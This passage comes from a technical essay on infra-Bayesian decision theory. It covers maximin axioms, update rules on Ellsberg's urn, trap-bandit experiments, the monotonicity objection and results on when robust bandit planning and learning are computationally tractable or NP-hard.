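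- If f is at least as good as g in every state, then f is at least as good as g overall.
- If f is better than g, it stays better when the agent mixes both, in the same proportion, with an act that gives the same lottery in every state. This is certainty-independence.
- If f and g are equally good, then a mixture of the two is at least as good as either. This is uncertainty aversion.
- The agent is not indifferent between all acts.

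In the published version, Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent satisfies the first five axioms exactly when there is a utility function and a closed convex set of distributions such that the agent prefers the act with the higher worst-case expected utility. Adding the sixth axiom makes the set unique.

The theory departs from ordinary expected utility in the two named axioms. Suppose urn B has between 30 and 70 black balls and the prize is $100. A bet on black and a bet on red each have a worst-case value of $30. But if the agent tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, it has a one-in-two chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so this mixture is worth $50. Under the ordinary independence axiom, a mixture of two equally good bets can't be better than both. Certainty-independence avoids the conflict because it covers only mixtures with an act that pays the same in every state, and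 such an act can't hedge against anything.

These axioms show that maximin is a coherent way to choose, but they can't settle whether an agent is too pessimistic. Uncertainty aversion is itself a mild form of pessimism, and a critic can reject it without contradiction. The axioms also don't determine how wide the set should be, since an agent can satisfy all of them whether its set contains a single distribution or every distribution.

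In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, the set summarizes the agent's preferences, whereas a partial hypothesis is also a claim about the environment, which can be true or false. They mention an interpretation closer to infra-Bayesianism, in which the set contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem. Under that interpretation, their axioms support the minimax criterion that Abraham Wald proposed for cases where no prior exists or the experimenter doesn't know it.

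### Other rules for the same sets

An agent can also be less cautious than maximin without assigning probabilities within a set. Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule compares each action with the one that would have been best in hindsight, and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. A rule associated with Leonid Hurwicz takes a weighted average of each action's best and worst cases. Suppose a steady arm gives 1 point with probability exactly 0.35, and a variable arm gives 1 point with a probability anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9.

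| Rule | Steady arm | Variable arm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst-case reward) | 0.35 | 0.30 | Steady |
| Minimax regret (largest shortfall) | 0.55 | 0.05 | Variable |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | 0.35 | 0.60 | Variable |

Maximin gives up a possible gain of 0.55 points a round to avoid a possible loss of 0.05. Most people would probably choose the variable arm here, and the Hurwicz rule also picks it unless the worst case gets more than 11/12 of the weight.

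In return, maximin guarantees the highest worst-case payoff. If the variable arm's range ran from 0 to 0.9, minimax regret and the equally weighted Hurwicz rule would still choose it, and the agent might earn nothing instead of a certain 0.35. Whether the guarantee is worth giving up a possible higher payoff depends on how much a bad result matters, so the answer may differ between a slot machine and a power station.

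Kosoy notes that minimax regret reduces to maximin if hypotheses may depend on the reward function. The agent subtracts the best reward available in each environment from its own reward there, then maximizes the worst-case difference. The same formalism could therefore describe a less cautious agent. But that agent would be compared with the best policy in hindsight, which is much harder to match in some robust decision processes.

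Economists have also developed smoother rules. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2008) describes one in which the agent assigns probabilities to the distributions in the set, but penalizes actions whose expected reward varies a lot across them. A designer can adjust the strength of this penalty. However, the rule needs a probability for every member of the set, which partial hypotheses were meant to avoid.

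### Updating on Ellsberg's urn

Maximin has another problem when information arrives between planning and acting. Ellsberg's three-colour urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. The agent then chooses between a bet that wins on black or yellow and a bet that wins on red or yellow, each worth 1 point.

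Before the draw, "black or yellow" wins with a probability of exactly 2/3. The probability that "red or yellow" wins could be as low as 1/3, if there are no yellow balls. Under maximin, "black or yellow" is therefore the better bet. Both bets win if the ball is yellow, so the plan matters only if the announcement is "not yellow".

Suppose the announcement is "not yellow", and the agent updates every distribution in its set separately by Bayes' rule. If all 60 uncertain balls are yellow, black is impossible, so the worst-case probability of black is 0. The worst case for red is an urn with 60 black balls, where the probability of red is 1/3. The agent now prefers to bet on red and abandons its plan, even though the plan covered this announcement. Before the draw, it would have given up as much as 1/3 of a point for a device that stopped it from changing its mind.

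Separate updating discards information about how likely the announcement was under each urn. An urn without yellow balls was certain to produce the announcement "not yellow", while an urn with 60 yellow balls had only a one-in-three chance of producing it. After separate updating, both urns count equally when the agent looks for the worst case.

The infra-Bayesian rule keeps this information by turning each distribution into a pair. One part consists of the original probabilities of the outcomes that are still possible, without scaling them up to add to 1. The other is an offset, which is the expected reward from the outcomes that the observation has ruled out. Aryal and colleagues write the step as

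(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

Here λμ is a probability distribution μ multiplied by a scale factor λ, and b is the offset so far. L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and g is the reward. A final step rescales the set so that a constant reward of 0 has value 0 and a constant reward of 1 has value 1. This step changes nothing in the urn example.

A yellow ball would have won either bet, so the offset here is the probability of yellow. The value of each bet is now the remaining probability of its colour plus the offset.

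| Yellow balls | Red | Black | Offset | Value of betting on black | Value of betting on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The worst case is 2/3 for black and 1/3 for red, as it was before the draw, so the agent keeps to its plan. The urn with 60 yellow balls no longer dominates the calculation, because most of its value comes from the offset, which doesn't depend on what the agent does now.

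The drawback is that the agent's choice depends on rewards in a branch that did not happen. Suppose a yellow ball loses both bets instead of winning them. Before the draw, the bet on red is worth 1/3 and the bet on black is worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent plans to bet on red. After "not yellow", the offset is 0 and the agent still bets on red. The urn, the announcement and the two remaining bets are the same as before, but the agent makes the opposite choice because of what a yellow ball would have paid.

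No other update rule can avoid this while keeping both plans. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) point out that the two problems are identical once yellow is ruled out. An agent that considers only what can still happen must therefore choose the same bet in both, which breaks one of its plans. They found that the existing rules for updating sets of priors all failed in at least one of the two problems. Their own solution applies Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions, chosen according to the plan and the available options.

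The reversal can also occur when the agent knows more about the urn. In Hanany and Klibanoff's version, one colour has a probability of exactly 1/3 and each of the others has a probability between 1/4 and 5/12. After separate updating, the worst-case probability is 4/9 for the colour with the known probability and 3/7 for the other remaining colour. This small difference is enough to reverse one of the plans.

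Kosoy acknowledges that the infra-Bayesian rule is not entirely new. An equivalent rule appears in a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler, in which the agent's updated preferences depend on what it assumes it would have received if the event had not occurred. According to Pires, they argued that an uncertainty-averse agent should assume the best possible prize. This means keeping only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability and updating those by Bayes' rule. In the three-colour urn, only the distribution without yellow balls would remain, so the agent would bet on black in both problems. It would keep its plan when yellow wins but break it when yellow loses. The offset avoids breaking the plan by using the reward that yellow would actually have brought.

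An agent that updates this way can't separate its beliefs from its goals, because it needs to know its reward function and what it would have done in the other branches before it can learn from an observation. Many people would find this unnatural. In a laboratory version of the three-colour problem, more subjects ignored the ruled-out branch than kept to their original plan, and the difference was larger among subjects who disliked ambiguity.

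Kosoy replies that regret bounds measure a policy's performance from the start, so an algorithm meant to satisfy them should keep acting as it would have chosen to at the start. She also thinks that good learning algorithms matter more in practice than a good update rule. The algorithms for robust bandits support this view, because their guarantees don't rely on offsets and so aren't affected by an objection to the update rule.

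### Two bandit experiments

Aryal and colleagues implemented the update rule and measured what an agent gains and loses from worst-case reasoning. They first checked that an infra-Bayesian agent with a single distribution behaves like a Bayesian one. In four two-armed bandits with matched random seeds, the two agents' results were identical.

In the interval bandit, arm 1 yields a point with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and the infra-Bayesian agent always chooses arm 2. It can lose at most 0.3 points a round compared with an agent that always knows the better arm, which happens when arm 1's probability is 0.7 and arm 2's is 0.4. A Bayesian who is certain that arm 1 is better can lose 0.5 points a round. But the experiment is weak evidence about whether maximin is too pessimistic, because arm 2's range is arm 1's range moved up by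 0.1, so minimax regret and every version of the Hurwicz rule would also choose arm 2.

A second hypothesis could change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent also gave weight w to a narrower hypothesis, under which arm 1 always pays with a probability of at least 0.6, while arm 2 may still pay with a probability as low as 0.4. The value of one pull would then be 0.6w + 0.3(1 − w) for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, so the agent would prefer arm 1 if w exceeded one third.

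The trap bandit is more informative because caution there means giving up reward. One arm gives 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The agent doesn't know which is which, or whether the world is safe or risky. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm is also a trap that sometimes loses the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is the 0.7 arm, but treats the safe and risky worlds as a set, without assigning them probabilities. The Bayesian agents give the risky world a prior probability, which may be badly wrong.

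The table gives results for agents that always take the action with the highest current value. Regret here is how far an agent falls short of the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 9.6 | 144 | 0.040 |
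| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 609.6 | 960 | 0.650 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0.000 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.015 |

The regrets imply that each run had 100 pulls and that the trap had a 1% chance of going off on each pull of the trapped arm. With a 1% chance of losing 1,000 points, a pull of that arm is worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 points on average, 9.6 less than a pull of the other arm. Over 100 pulls, that difference adds up to 960, the highest regret in the table. These numbers also roughly match the catastrophe rate of 0.65 for the Bayesian with the wrong prior, since an agent that keeps pulling the trapped arm until the trap goes off would suffer a catastrophe within 100 pulls in about 63% of runs.

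In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 points of regret. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 therefore means it pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It could learn which arm gave the higher reward, but it used this knowledge to avoid that arm.

Let q be the agent's probability that an arm is the better-paying one. The arm is worth 0.3 + 0.4q in a safe world and 0.3 − 9.6q in a risky world. The risky value is always lower, so the agent uses it and prefers the arm with the smaller q. At first q is 0.5 for both arms. If the agent pulls one and gets a point, that arm's q rises to 0.7 and its worst-case value falls from about −4.5 to −6.4, while the other arm's value rises to about −2.6. The agent therefore switches arms after a win. Only pulls of the better arm can provide evidence that the world is safe, and the agent hardly ever makes them.

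Over 100 pulls, this caution is easy to defend. If an agent knows which arm has the higher reward, pulling it gains 0.4 points in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so a single pull is worthwhile only if the probability of a risky world is below 4%. A Bayesian who thought a risky world more likely than that would also avoid the arm. The Bayesian with a 99% prior on a risky world therefore got the same results as maximin, and one who started at even odds would have been just as cautious. The poor result in the third row of the table required a Bayesian who gave a risky world a 1% probability when the world was risky 99% of the time. Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the agent's current beliefs and acts on it, hardly helped that Bayesian, whose median regret was still 595.2.

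Aryal and colleagues present the experiment as a case of misspecification, but that Bayesian's hypothesis class contained the true world. The Bayesian gave the true world too little weight, and one catastrophe was enough to correct this. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a bad prior, not the effect of leaving the true environment out of the class. A test of non-realizability would need an environment that none of the Bayesian's hypotheses describes, such as one where the chance of a catastrophe changes over time in a way the agent can't model.

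### Worlds worse than the default

Some critics object that Murphy always pushes outcomes toward the worse. An agent that assumes anything it doesn't know will hurt it may misjudge situations that are already worse than chance would make them. For example, random guessing scores 20% on average on a multiple-choice test with five options, so adding randomness helps someone who has been choosing wrong answers on purpose. One critic proposed measuring utility relative to the state that complete disorder would produce and having Murphy push toward that state from either side. But an agent that knows how guessing works has a partial hypothesis under which a random answer has a 20% chance of being right, and Murphy can't lower this. The objection applies only where the agent has no informative hypothesis about the effects of disorder.

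A more troubling result is the monotonicity principle, under which an agent acts as if no event had negative value. The principle came out of infra-Bayesian physicalism, a version of the theory whose hypotheses concern which computations the universe runs, but Matolcsi argues that the problem is more general. Suppose an agent thinks each additional identical copy of some suffering adds less harm than the last, and a millionth copy almost none. If it has no hypothesis about the unobserved parts of the universe, it must assume they already contain vast numbers of copies of every possible torment and no copies of anything good. Creating one more tormented person then seems to do almost no harm, so the agent would do it for a benefit as small as getting a child an ice cream.

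Kosoy replied that the principle follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows any computation to be running somewhere. She later proposed a version of physicalism without the principle. She still thinks an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't, which would limit the guarantees available to an agent that wants to prevent something. Matolcsi's argument also depends on a set wide enough to include a universe full of hidden torment. If a hypothesis limited how much torment there could be, adding more would again count as harm.

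### What belongs in a set

The trap bandit also shows how much it matters whether the designer puts an uncertainty into a set or into the prior. Suppose the run lasts a million pulls and the agent already knows which arm gives higher rewards. It could pull that arm until the first catastrophe and then switch permanently. Compared with never touching the trap, this strategy would lose an expected 960 points over an expected 100 pulls in a risky world, but gain 400,000 points in a safe one.

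An agent that has put "safe" and "risky" into one set will still refuse to run the experiment, because its worst case is the risky world, where experimenting lowers its expected total from 300,000 points to 299,040. If the designer instead makes them two separate hypotheses and gives the safe one probability p, the agent will run the experiment whenever 400,000p is greater than 960(1 − p), which means any p above about 0.24%. In a run of only 100 pulls, p would have to be above about 94% for the experiment to be worthwhile.

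Kosoy's claim that infra-Bayesianism assumes the worst only of what is unknowable is therefore better read as advice to designers than as a description of every infra-Bayesian agent. A million pulls are enough to find out whether the world is safe, but the agent with a single set assumes the worst anyway. To follow the advice, a designer has to put a prior over whatever the agent could find out without losing too much reward, and use sets only for the rest. The exact weights in the prior matter less as the agent's horizon grows, since even a 1% chance of a safe world would justify the long experiment.

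Adding narrower hypotheses beside a wide one doesn't help when something really is unpredictable, such as the behaviour of an opponent who adapts to the agent. Maximin will then keep choosing the steady arm over a variable arm that might give more than twice the reward. A designer who finds this too cautious needs a different decision rule, because no true hypothesis would raise the variable arm's worst-case reward.

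## Whether such agents can be computed

A richer hypothesis class may keep an agent from mistakes like touching a hot stove, but the agent has to be able to compute with it. Planning means finding the best action when the agent already knows which hypothesis is true. Learning also requires the agent to infer a good hypothesis from observations. A class broad enough for the real world may contain so many hypotheses, or such complicated ones, that the agent can do neither.

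Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Checking every subset of n items takes 2^n steps, or about 10^15 for 50 items, so it doesn't run in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Very few computer scientists expect such an algorithm to exist.

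### Costs that Bayesian agents share

Bayesian agents have all of these difficulties too. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, finding the best policy under a prior is usually intractable in both theories, so the post mostly studies policies with low regret instead. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of the research programme that includes infra-Bayesianism, notes that polynomial-time algorithms come close to Bayes-optimal behaviour only for narrow priors, such as priors over Markov decision processes with few states. A model of the world with 100 objects, each with ten possible states, already has 10^100 states. If the environment may contain traps, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, and this holds with only a few deterministic hypotheses.

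An agent can use a hypothesis only if it can find a good policy for that hypothesis, which usually rules out any hypothesis too complex for the agent to simulate.

Partial hypotheses might make computation easier, because they leave things out, or harder, because the agent has to work out what Murphy would do. In 2023 Kosoy listed the computational complexity of learning in robust bandits as an open problem. In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak answered much of it by finding a class of robust bandits with an efficient learner and proving that several small extensions of that class almost certainly have none.

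A learner is called efficient if its running time is polynomial in the number of rounds T and in the length of the problem's description, and its regret is at most a polynomial in that length times T^(1−α), for some fixed α above 0. The regret bound is needed because, if average regret only had to go to zero eventually, a learner with an exponentially slow algorithm could delay running it until T was large enough for the running time to count as polynomial in T.

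### Balls and linear constraints

In the tractable case, the arms form a ball in some number of dimensions, and the outcomes form another. (An interval is a one-dimensional ball and a disc a two-dimensional one.) The reward is linear in the arm x and the outcome y. Each hypothesis constrains the average outcome through linear equations,

Cy + Bx + d = 0,

where the matrices B and C and the vector d differ between hypotheses. Murphy may choose any distribution whose average satisfies the equations of the true hypothesis and lies in the outcome ball.

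Suppose an arm is a number x between −1 and 1, an outcome is a point (u, s) in a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin, and the reward is s. The true hypothesis fixes the average of u at 0.6x but doesn't fix the average of s. Murphy then chooses the lowest average of s that the disc allows, so the worst-case reward is −√(1 − 0.36x²). This is −1 for x = 0 and −0.8 for x = 1 or x = −1, because the disc leaves less room for a low s when u is farther from 0. The learner doesn't know that u averages 0.6x. For all it knows, u might average 0.2 − 0.3x, or the average of s might be half the average of u.

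The solution set of the equations also must not be nearly tangent to the outcome ball, for the reason given earlier for the sine factor in Kosoy's bound. Kosoy and Pathak rule this out with a transversality condition. For a fixed number S between 0 and 1, any point that satisfies the equations but lies outside the ball must be at least S times as far from the ball as it is from the nearest permitted outcome. The hypothesis in the example meets this condition with S = 0.8.

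The example shows why planning is harder with partial hypotheses than with complete ones. If a complete hypothesis makes the average outcome a linear function of the arm, the expected reward is linear too, and finding the best arm is routine. A partial hypothesis with linear constraints makes the worst-case reward a convex function, shaped like a bowl. Its highest points are on the rim, and there may be many separate peaks, like the two at x = 1 and x = −1. An algorithm that only moves uphill can stop at one that isn't the highest. The difficulty depends on the shapes of the two sets.

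### Learning with an ellipsoid

Kosoy and Pathak's first learner, used earlier to check Kosoy's reply about the stove, represents its guess about each arm's average outcomes as an ellipsoid. It combines the arm and the outcome into one vector, w = (1, x, y), which in the example is (1, x, u, s). The vectors that satisfy the true equations form a subspace, which in the example consists of the vectors with u = 0.6x.

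If the learner could see exact averages, it could take the subspace they span. But real averages are noisy, and a few noisy vectors soon span the whole space. An ellipsoid can instead be long in the directions the outcomes have clearly taken and thin in directions where the learner has seen only noise.

The algorithm divides the T rounds into blocks of n rounds and proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a tiny ball of radius 1/√n around the origin.
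2. For each arm x, treat y as a possible average outcome if (1, x, y) lies inside the ellipsoid.
3. If some arm has no possible outcome, play that arm for a whole block. Otherwise, play the arm with the best worst case among its possible outcomes.
4. Average the outcomes of the block. If the resulting vector lies outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid to include it. Then return to step 2.

In the first block, every arm lacks possible outcomes, because each vector begins with a 1 and the tiny ball doesn't reach that far.

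The noise in an average of n outcomes is of order 1/√n, and Kosoy and Pathak prove that the ellipsoid stays within about that distance of the true subspace. The learner's estimate of an arm's worst case is therefore never much too low. When a block's average falls inside the ellipsoid, the reward was at least the estimate for the chosen arm, which was the highest estimate. So the learner fell short of V* by at most about 1/√n per round, which adds up to at most about T/√n over all such blocks.

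A block that ends with a stretch may go much worse and cost the learner something of order n. But each stretch increases the ellipsoid's volume by a factor of at least √2, and since the vectors have limited length, only about log n stretches can occur. Leaving out logarithms, the total regret is of order

n + T/√n.

With a million rounds, blocks of 10,000 make both terms equal to 10,000. Blocks of 1,000 would raise the second term to about 32,000, and blocks of 100,000 would raise the first to 100,000. In general, the best block length is about T^(2/3), which gives regret of the same order.

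### Ending blocks early

This learner wastes rounds. Even if the first few outcomes are wildly inconsistent with its guess, it plays the arm until the block is over. The second algorithm replaces the ellipsoid's sharp boundary with a penalty p(x, y), which is small for outcomes in directions the learner has already seen and large for unfamiliar ones. The score of an arm is

the minimum of r(x, y) + λ · p(x, y) over every y in the outcome ball,

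with λ set to about √T. The learner plays the arm with the highest score. An arm whose outcomes are all unfamiliar gets a very high score, so the learner tries it.

After each round, the learner multiplies the penalty of the average outcome so far by the number of rounds in the block, and it ends the block when the product reaches 1. A block ends after two rounds if the penalty is 0.5, but can last 10,000 rounds if it is 0.0001. The regret of a block of k rounds is at most about λ + k/λ. There are about log T blocks, so the total regret is about λ · log T + T/λ. Choosing λ = √T makes this of order √T, up to logarithms, and no algorithm can beat this rate. Over a million rounds, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000.

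The OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from Kosoy and Pathak's accumulated notes. The T^(2/3) bound and the hardness results were mostly their own work.

An efficient algorithm in this sense may still be slow to become useful. With all constants included, the regret bound for the small example above is still about 1 point per round after a trillion rounds, when rewards range from −1 to 1. Kosoy and Pathak did not try to keep the constants in the proof small, so the algorithm may do far better than its bound, but they report no experiments.

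### Choosing the arm in polynomial time

Both algorithms have to find the arm with the highest score, where an arm's score is a minimum over outcomes. This minimum is easy to compute for a single arm, but there are infinitely many arms, so the learner can't compute it for every one.

Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to turn the minimum into a maximum. In the first algorithm, the worst outcome must lie in the outcome ball and its vector must lie in the ellipsoid. A relaxed version of the problem lets Murphy pick a separate point for each condition and adds a weighted penalty for any difference between the two points. Murphy can still pick the same point twice without a penalty, so any choice of weights gives a lower bound on the true worst case. Each point now has to meet only one condition, for which the minimum has a simple formula. With the best weights, the lower bound equals the true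 worst case. Finding the arm with the best worst case thus becomes a single maximization over arms and weights together.

This maximization can still have several peaks, because its formula multiplies prices by coordinates of the arm. However, Kosoy and Pathak write it with nine quadratic constraints for the first algorithm and six for the second, however many dimensions the balls have. The mathematician Daniel Bienstock had proved that an algorithm can solve such problems to any accuracy in polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed. An approximate answer is enough, because an error of 1/T in each round adds at most 1 to the total regret.

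The number of constraints stays fixed because a single quadratic inequality describes a ball in any dimension, whereas describing a cube in 50 dimensions takes 100 linear inequalities.

### Where planning becomes hard

Kosoy and Pathak prove that a learning problem is hard by first showing that an efficient learner could be used to plan efficiently. The planner runs the learner on a known hypothesis, in a simulation where the adversary always picks the worst outcome the hypothesis permits. After enough rounds, it stops and returns the arm from a round picked at random. The learner's average regret is small by then, so this arm is probably close to the best. If planning is NP-hard, an efficient learner would therefore give a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in NP.

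Planning becomes NP-hard if the outcomes still form a ball but the arms form a cube. The proof extends the example with the disc. It encodes the problem MAX-CUT, which asks how to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An arm gives each point i a number xᵢ between −1 and 1. The outcome has one coordinate for each link, which the hypothesis sets to a small multiple of xᵢ − xⱼ, and one coordinate s that it leaves open. The reward is s. As before, larger fixed coordinates leave Murphy less room to lower s, so the worst-case reward rises with

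the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all links.

The sum is largest at a corner of the cube, where every number is 1 or −1. There, each link between the groups adds 4 and every other link adds 0, so the best arm is a solution to MAX-CUT. For a network of three points that are all linked, the maximum is 8, because no division can cut more than two of the three links. For 50 points, the cube has about 10^15 corners.

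Corners don't cause trouble if there are few of them. A simplex, which generalizes the triangle to any number of dimensions, has only one more corner than it has dimensions. If the arms form a simplex, the learner can treat its corners as a short list of arms and use an existing bandit algorithm.

With a simplex of outcomes, however, planning is hard even if the arms form a ball. The outcome now consists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and the reduction assigns two of them to each point of the network. The arm fixes the difference between the two numbers in each pair, and the reward is the sum of the numbers in all the pairs. Murphy can lower both numbers in a pair only until the smaller one is 0, so the worst-case reward is the sum of the absolute values of the differences. To maximize this sum, the planner must choose a sign for each point's difference, and the best choice of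 signs again gives a maximum cut.

This result probably matters more in practice, because probabilities form a simplex. If a delivery can be on time, late or cancelled, the average outcome is a list of three probabilities that add up to 1. A designer with many categories could get back to the tractable case by enclosing the simplex in a ball. Every true hypothesis would remain true, but the guarantee would be much weaker because Murphy could choose averages that can't occur. With ten categories and no other constraints, even the smallest such ball would lower the minimum probability of a given category from 0 to −0.8.

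In a third variation, both sets remain balls, but the equations may multiply coordinates of the outcome by coordinates of the arm. Kosoy and Pathak call these constraints trilinear because they are linear separately in the arm, the outcome and the unknown parameters. With them, a hypothesis can make parts of the outcome equal products of two or three of the arm's coordinates, up to a constant factor. The reward then becomes a cubic function of the arm. Its maximum determines the size of the largest clique in a network (the largest group of points that are all linked to each other), and finding that size is NP-hard.

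In this case, a Bayesian planner whose complete hypotheses gave the same average outcomes would face the same problem, because each arm has exactly one permitted average and Murphy has nothing to choose. With a cube of arms or a simplex of outcomes, planning would be easy if the hypotheses fixed every average as a linear function of the arm. The difficulty there comes from leaving some averages open and planning for the worst case.

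The √T regret bound of Kosoy's earlier algorithm IUCB also applies to the trilinear constraints. The bound therefore covers problems for which no learner is efficient, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm.

### When planning is easy but learning is hard

Kosoy and Pathak construct a robust bandit in which planning is easy but learning is not. It has n points, k of which form a hidden group. In each round, the learner picks a group of k points and then sees which pairs of points are linked. Its reward is the share of pairs within its chosen group that are linked. The hypothesis for a hidden group U is that every pair inside U is always linked, while any other pair may or may not be.

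If the learner knew U, planning would be trivial, since picking U guarantees a reward of 1. But suppose the adversary shows the same network, containing a clique of k points, in every round. The observations fit the hypothesis for that clique, so a learner with low regret has to pick a clique soon. An efficient learner would therefore be a fast algorithm for finding cliques.

The learner has enough data, because the first round shows it the entire network. With 100 points and groups of 10, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 hypotheses, but Appel and Kosoy's bound on estimation error is only about 36 when δ = 0.01. That bound concerns information, and a learner may have all the information it needs but be unable to use it.

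The search would be easy in a less hostile environment. Suppose that in every round a new fair coin toss for each pair outside U decided whether it was linked. After 20 rounds, the only pairs linked every time would almost certainly be those inside U, so the learner could identify the group. The adversary prevents this by using the same network in every round. A guarantee that must hold in every environment consistent with a hypothesis can therefore require much more computation than a guarantee for a typical one.

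These hardness results concern the worst case within each family of problems, so they don't show that every cube of arms or every network is difficult. A planner may do well on the ones it is given, but there would be no proof that it does well across the whole family.

### Storing only the corners

Aryal and colleagues took a different approach with their working agent. An infra-Bayesian belief set usually contains infinitely many pairs of a scaled distribution and an offset, so the agent can't store them one by one. But the expected reward is linear in these pairs, and the minimum of a linear function over a convex set with corners always occurs at a corner, so the agent can store just the corners. For "the probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.45", these are the two endpoints. The agent can also drop any corner that is never needed to find the worst case because another pair always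 gives a value at least as low. Aryal and colleagues call the remaining corners extremal minimal points.

The stored list doesn't grow as the agent learns, because the main step of the update can't create new corners. That step multiplies by fixed factors and adds to the offset, so it maps straight lines to straight lines, and a point between two others stays between them. Since the rounds of the bandits are independent, the agent can also compress its history into the number of pulls and the number of rewards for each arm.

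This works well for sets with few corners. But a disc has infinitely many, so the agent couldn't store Kosoy and Pathak's hypotheses this way. A box has few faces but many corners. If the reward probabilities of 20 arms each lie in an interval, the possible combinations form a box with about a million corners. An agent could treat the arms separately unless its hypothesis also linked them, for instance by limiting the sum of the probabilities.

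Choosing a policy is a further bottleneck. The agent computes the worst case of each candidate policy, which is manageable when a policy is a single choice made afresh each round. If the agent instead had to plan five yes-or-no decisions in a row and saw one bit after each, its plan would need an answer for each of 31 possible situations. There would then be 2^31, or about two billion, deterministic policies. Aryal and colleagues tested only problems without states, with finitely many outcomes and a handful of hypotheses. They leave open how to extend the agent to decisions with several steps and to large hypothesis classes, and how to replace exact calculation with neural networks or other approximations.

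### The search for a rich and tractable prior

None of these classes comes close to describing a household or a road, but Kosoy expects that a suitable one exists. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes what she is looking for, a "frugal universal prior". It should give simpler hypotheses more weight and contain models sophisticated enough for the real world. An agent should be able to find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis in polynomial time. If there are no traps, there should also be an efficient learner with a good regret bound. Kosoy remarked that this last requirement is probably stricter than the planning requirement, and the clique example shows that it can be for partial hypotheses.

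Kosoy's first piece of evidence is the bounded Solomonoff prior, which weights programs by their length but counts only those that stay within a limit on time or memory. The prior is rich, and an agent can compute it, but not quickly, because P ≠ NP. Kosoy thinks some variation on the prior might avoid this obstacle. The original prior would work if the agent had a device that instantly solved every problem solvable in polynomial memory.

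In a footnote, Kosoy connects the obstacle to one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This connection makes the obstacle look less accidental than she suggests. Cryptographers use one-way functions to build generators that expand a short secret seed into a long sequence that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. A program containing the generator and a 200-bit seed is a short, fast hypothesis that predicts the whole sequence. An exact Bayesian with a bounded Solomonoff prior would learn this hypothesis, so anyone who could compute the Bayesian's predictions could break the generator. Any prior that includes all short, fast programs has the same problem.

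Partial hypotheses can avoid this problem because they let an infra-Bayesian agent leave the generator's output open and still predict the rest of the world. The agent gives up only the reward from predicting bits that no efficient agent could predict anyway. Leaving things out therefore has a computational advantage, but only if the agent can efficiently represent what it keeps.

A broad hypothesis class can also make learning slow, however much computing power the agent has. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes an environment where the agent gets a reward only after it enters the right password. A 40-bit password has a very short description, but the agent needs about half a trillion attempts on average to find it. Any regret bound for a class that contains every such environment must therefore grow steeply with the length of the hypothesis.

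*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) discusses a similar exponential factor in computing time. A universal solver, which can in principle solve any task that some program solves, needs at most 2^ℓ times as long as the best specialized program, where ℓ is that program's length in bits. For 100 bits, the factor is about 10^30. But Solomonoff observed that experience lets a solver write shorter descriptions of useful programs, for example by reusing parts of old solutions. If experience cut the description to 30 bits, the factor would drop to about a billion. This supports Kosoy's optimism for agents whose new tasks resemble their old ones, but supports it less for agents whose new tasks don't.

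Kosoy's second piece of evidence is deep learning. She thinks it plausible that transformers, the networks behind current language models, already learn something like the frugal universal prior. GPT-6 Astra's contribution to the theory of robust bandits is an example of how much deep learning can do. But nobody has identified the class of hypotheses that transformers would be learning, or proved a regret bound for them over such a class.

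Deep learning is also evidence mainly about ordinary probabilistic prediction. A language model gives each possible next word a definite probability, which makes it a complete hypothesis about text. In Kosoy and Pathak's cube example, finding the best arm is easy when the hypothesis specifies linear averages for every coordinate, but NP-hard when it leaves a single coordinate open. So even if a rich and tractable class of complete hypotheses exists, a designer can't assume that it will stay tractable after widening its members into sets. Better networks don't remove this problem, because better prediction doesn't change the structure of the planning problem.

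Her third suggestion is Turing reinforcement learning, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* renames "metacognitive agents". In addition to its ordinary actions and observations, such an agent can run any program through an internal channel and see the output. It learns about programs much as it learns about the world, and its hypotheses about the world can mention programs it hasn't run. For the square-free sequence, it could hold the hypothesis "the bit is 1 whenever this program outputs 1".

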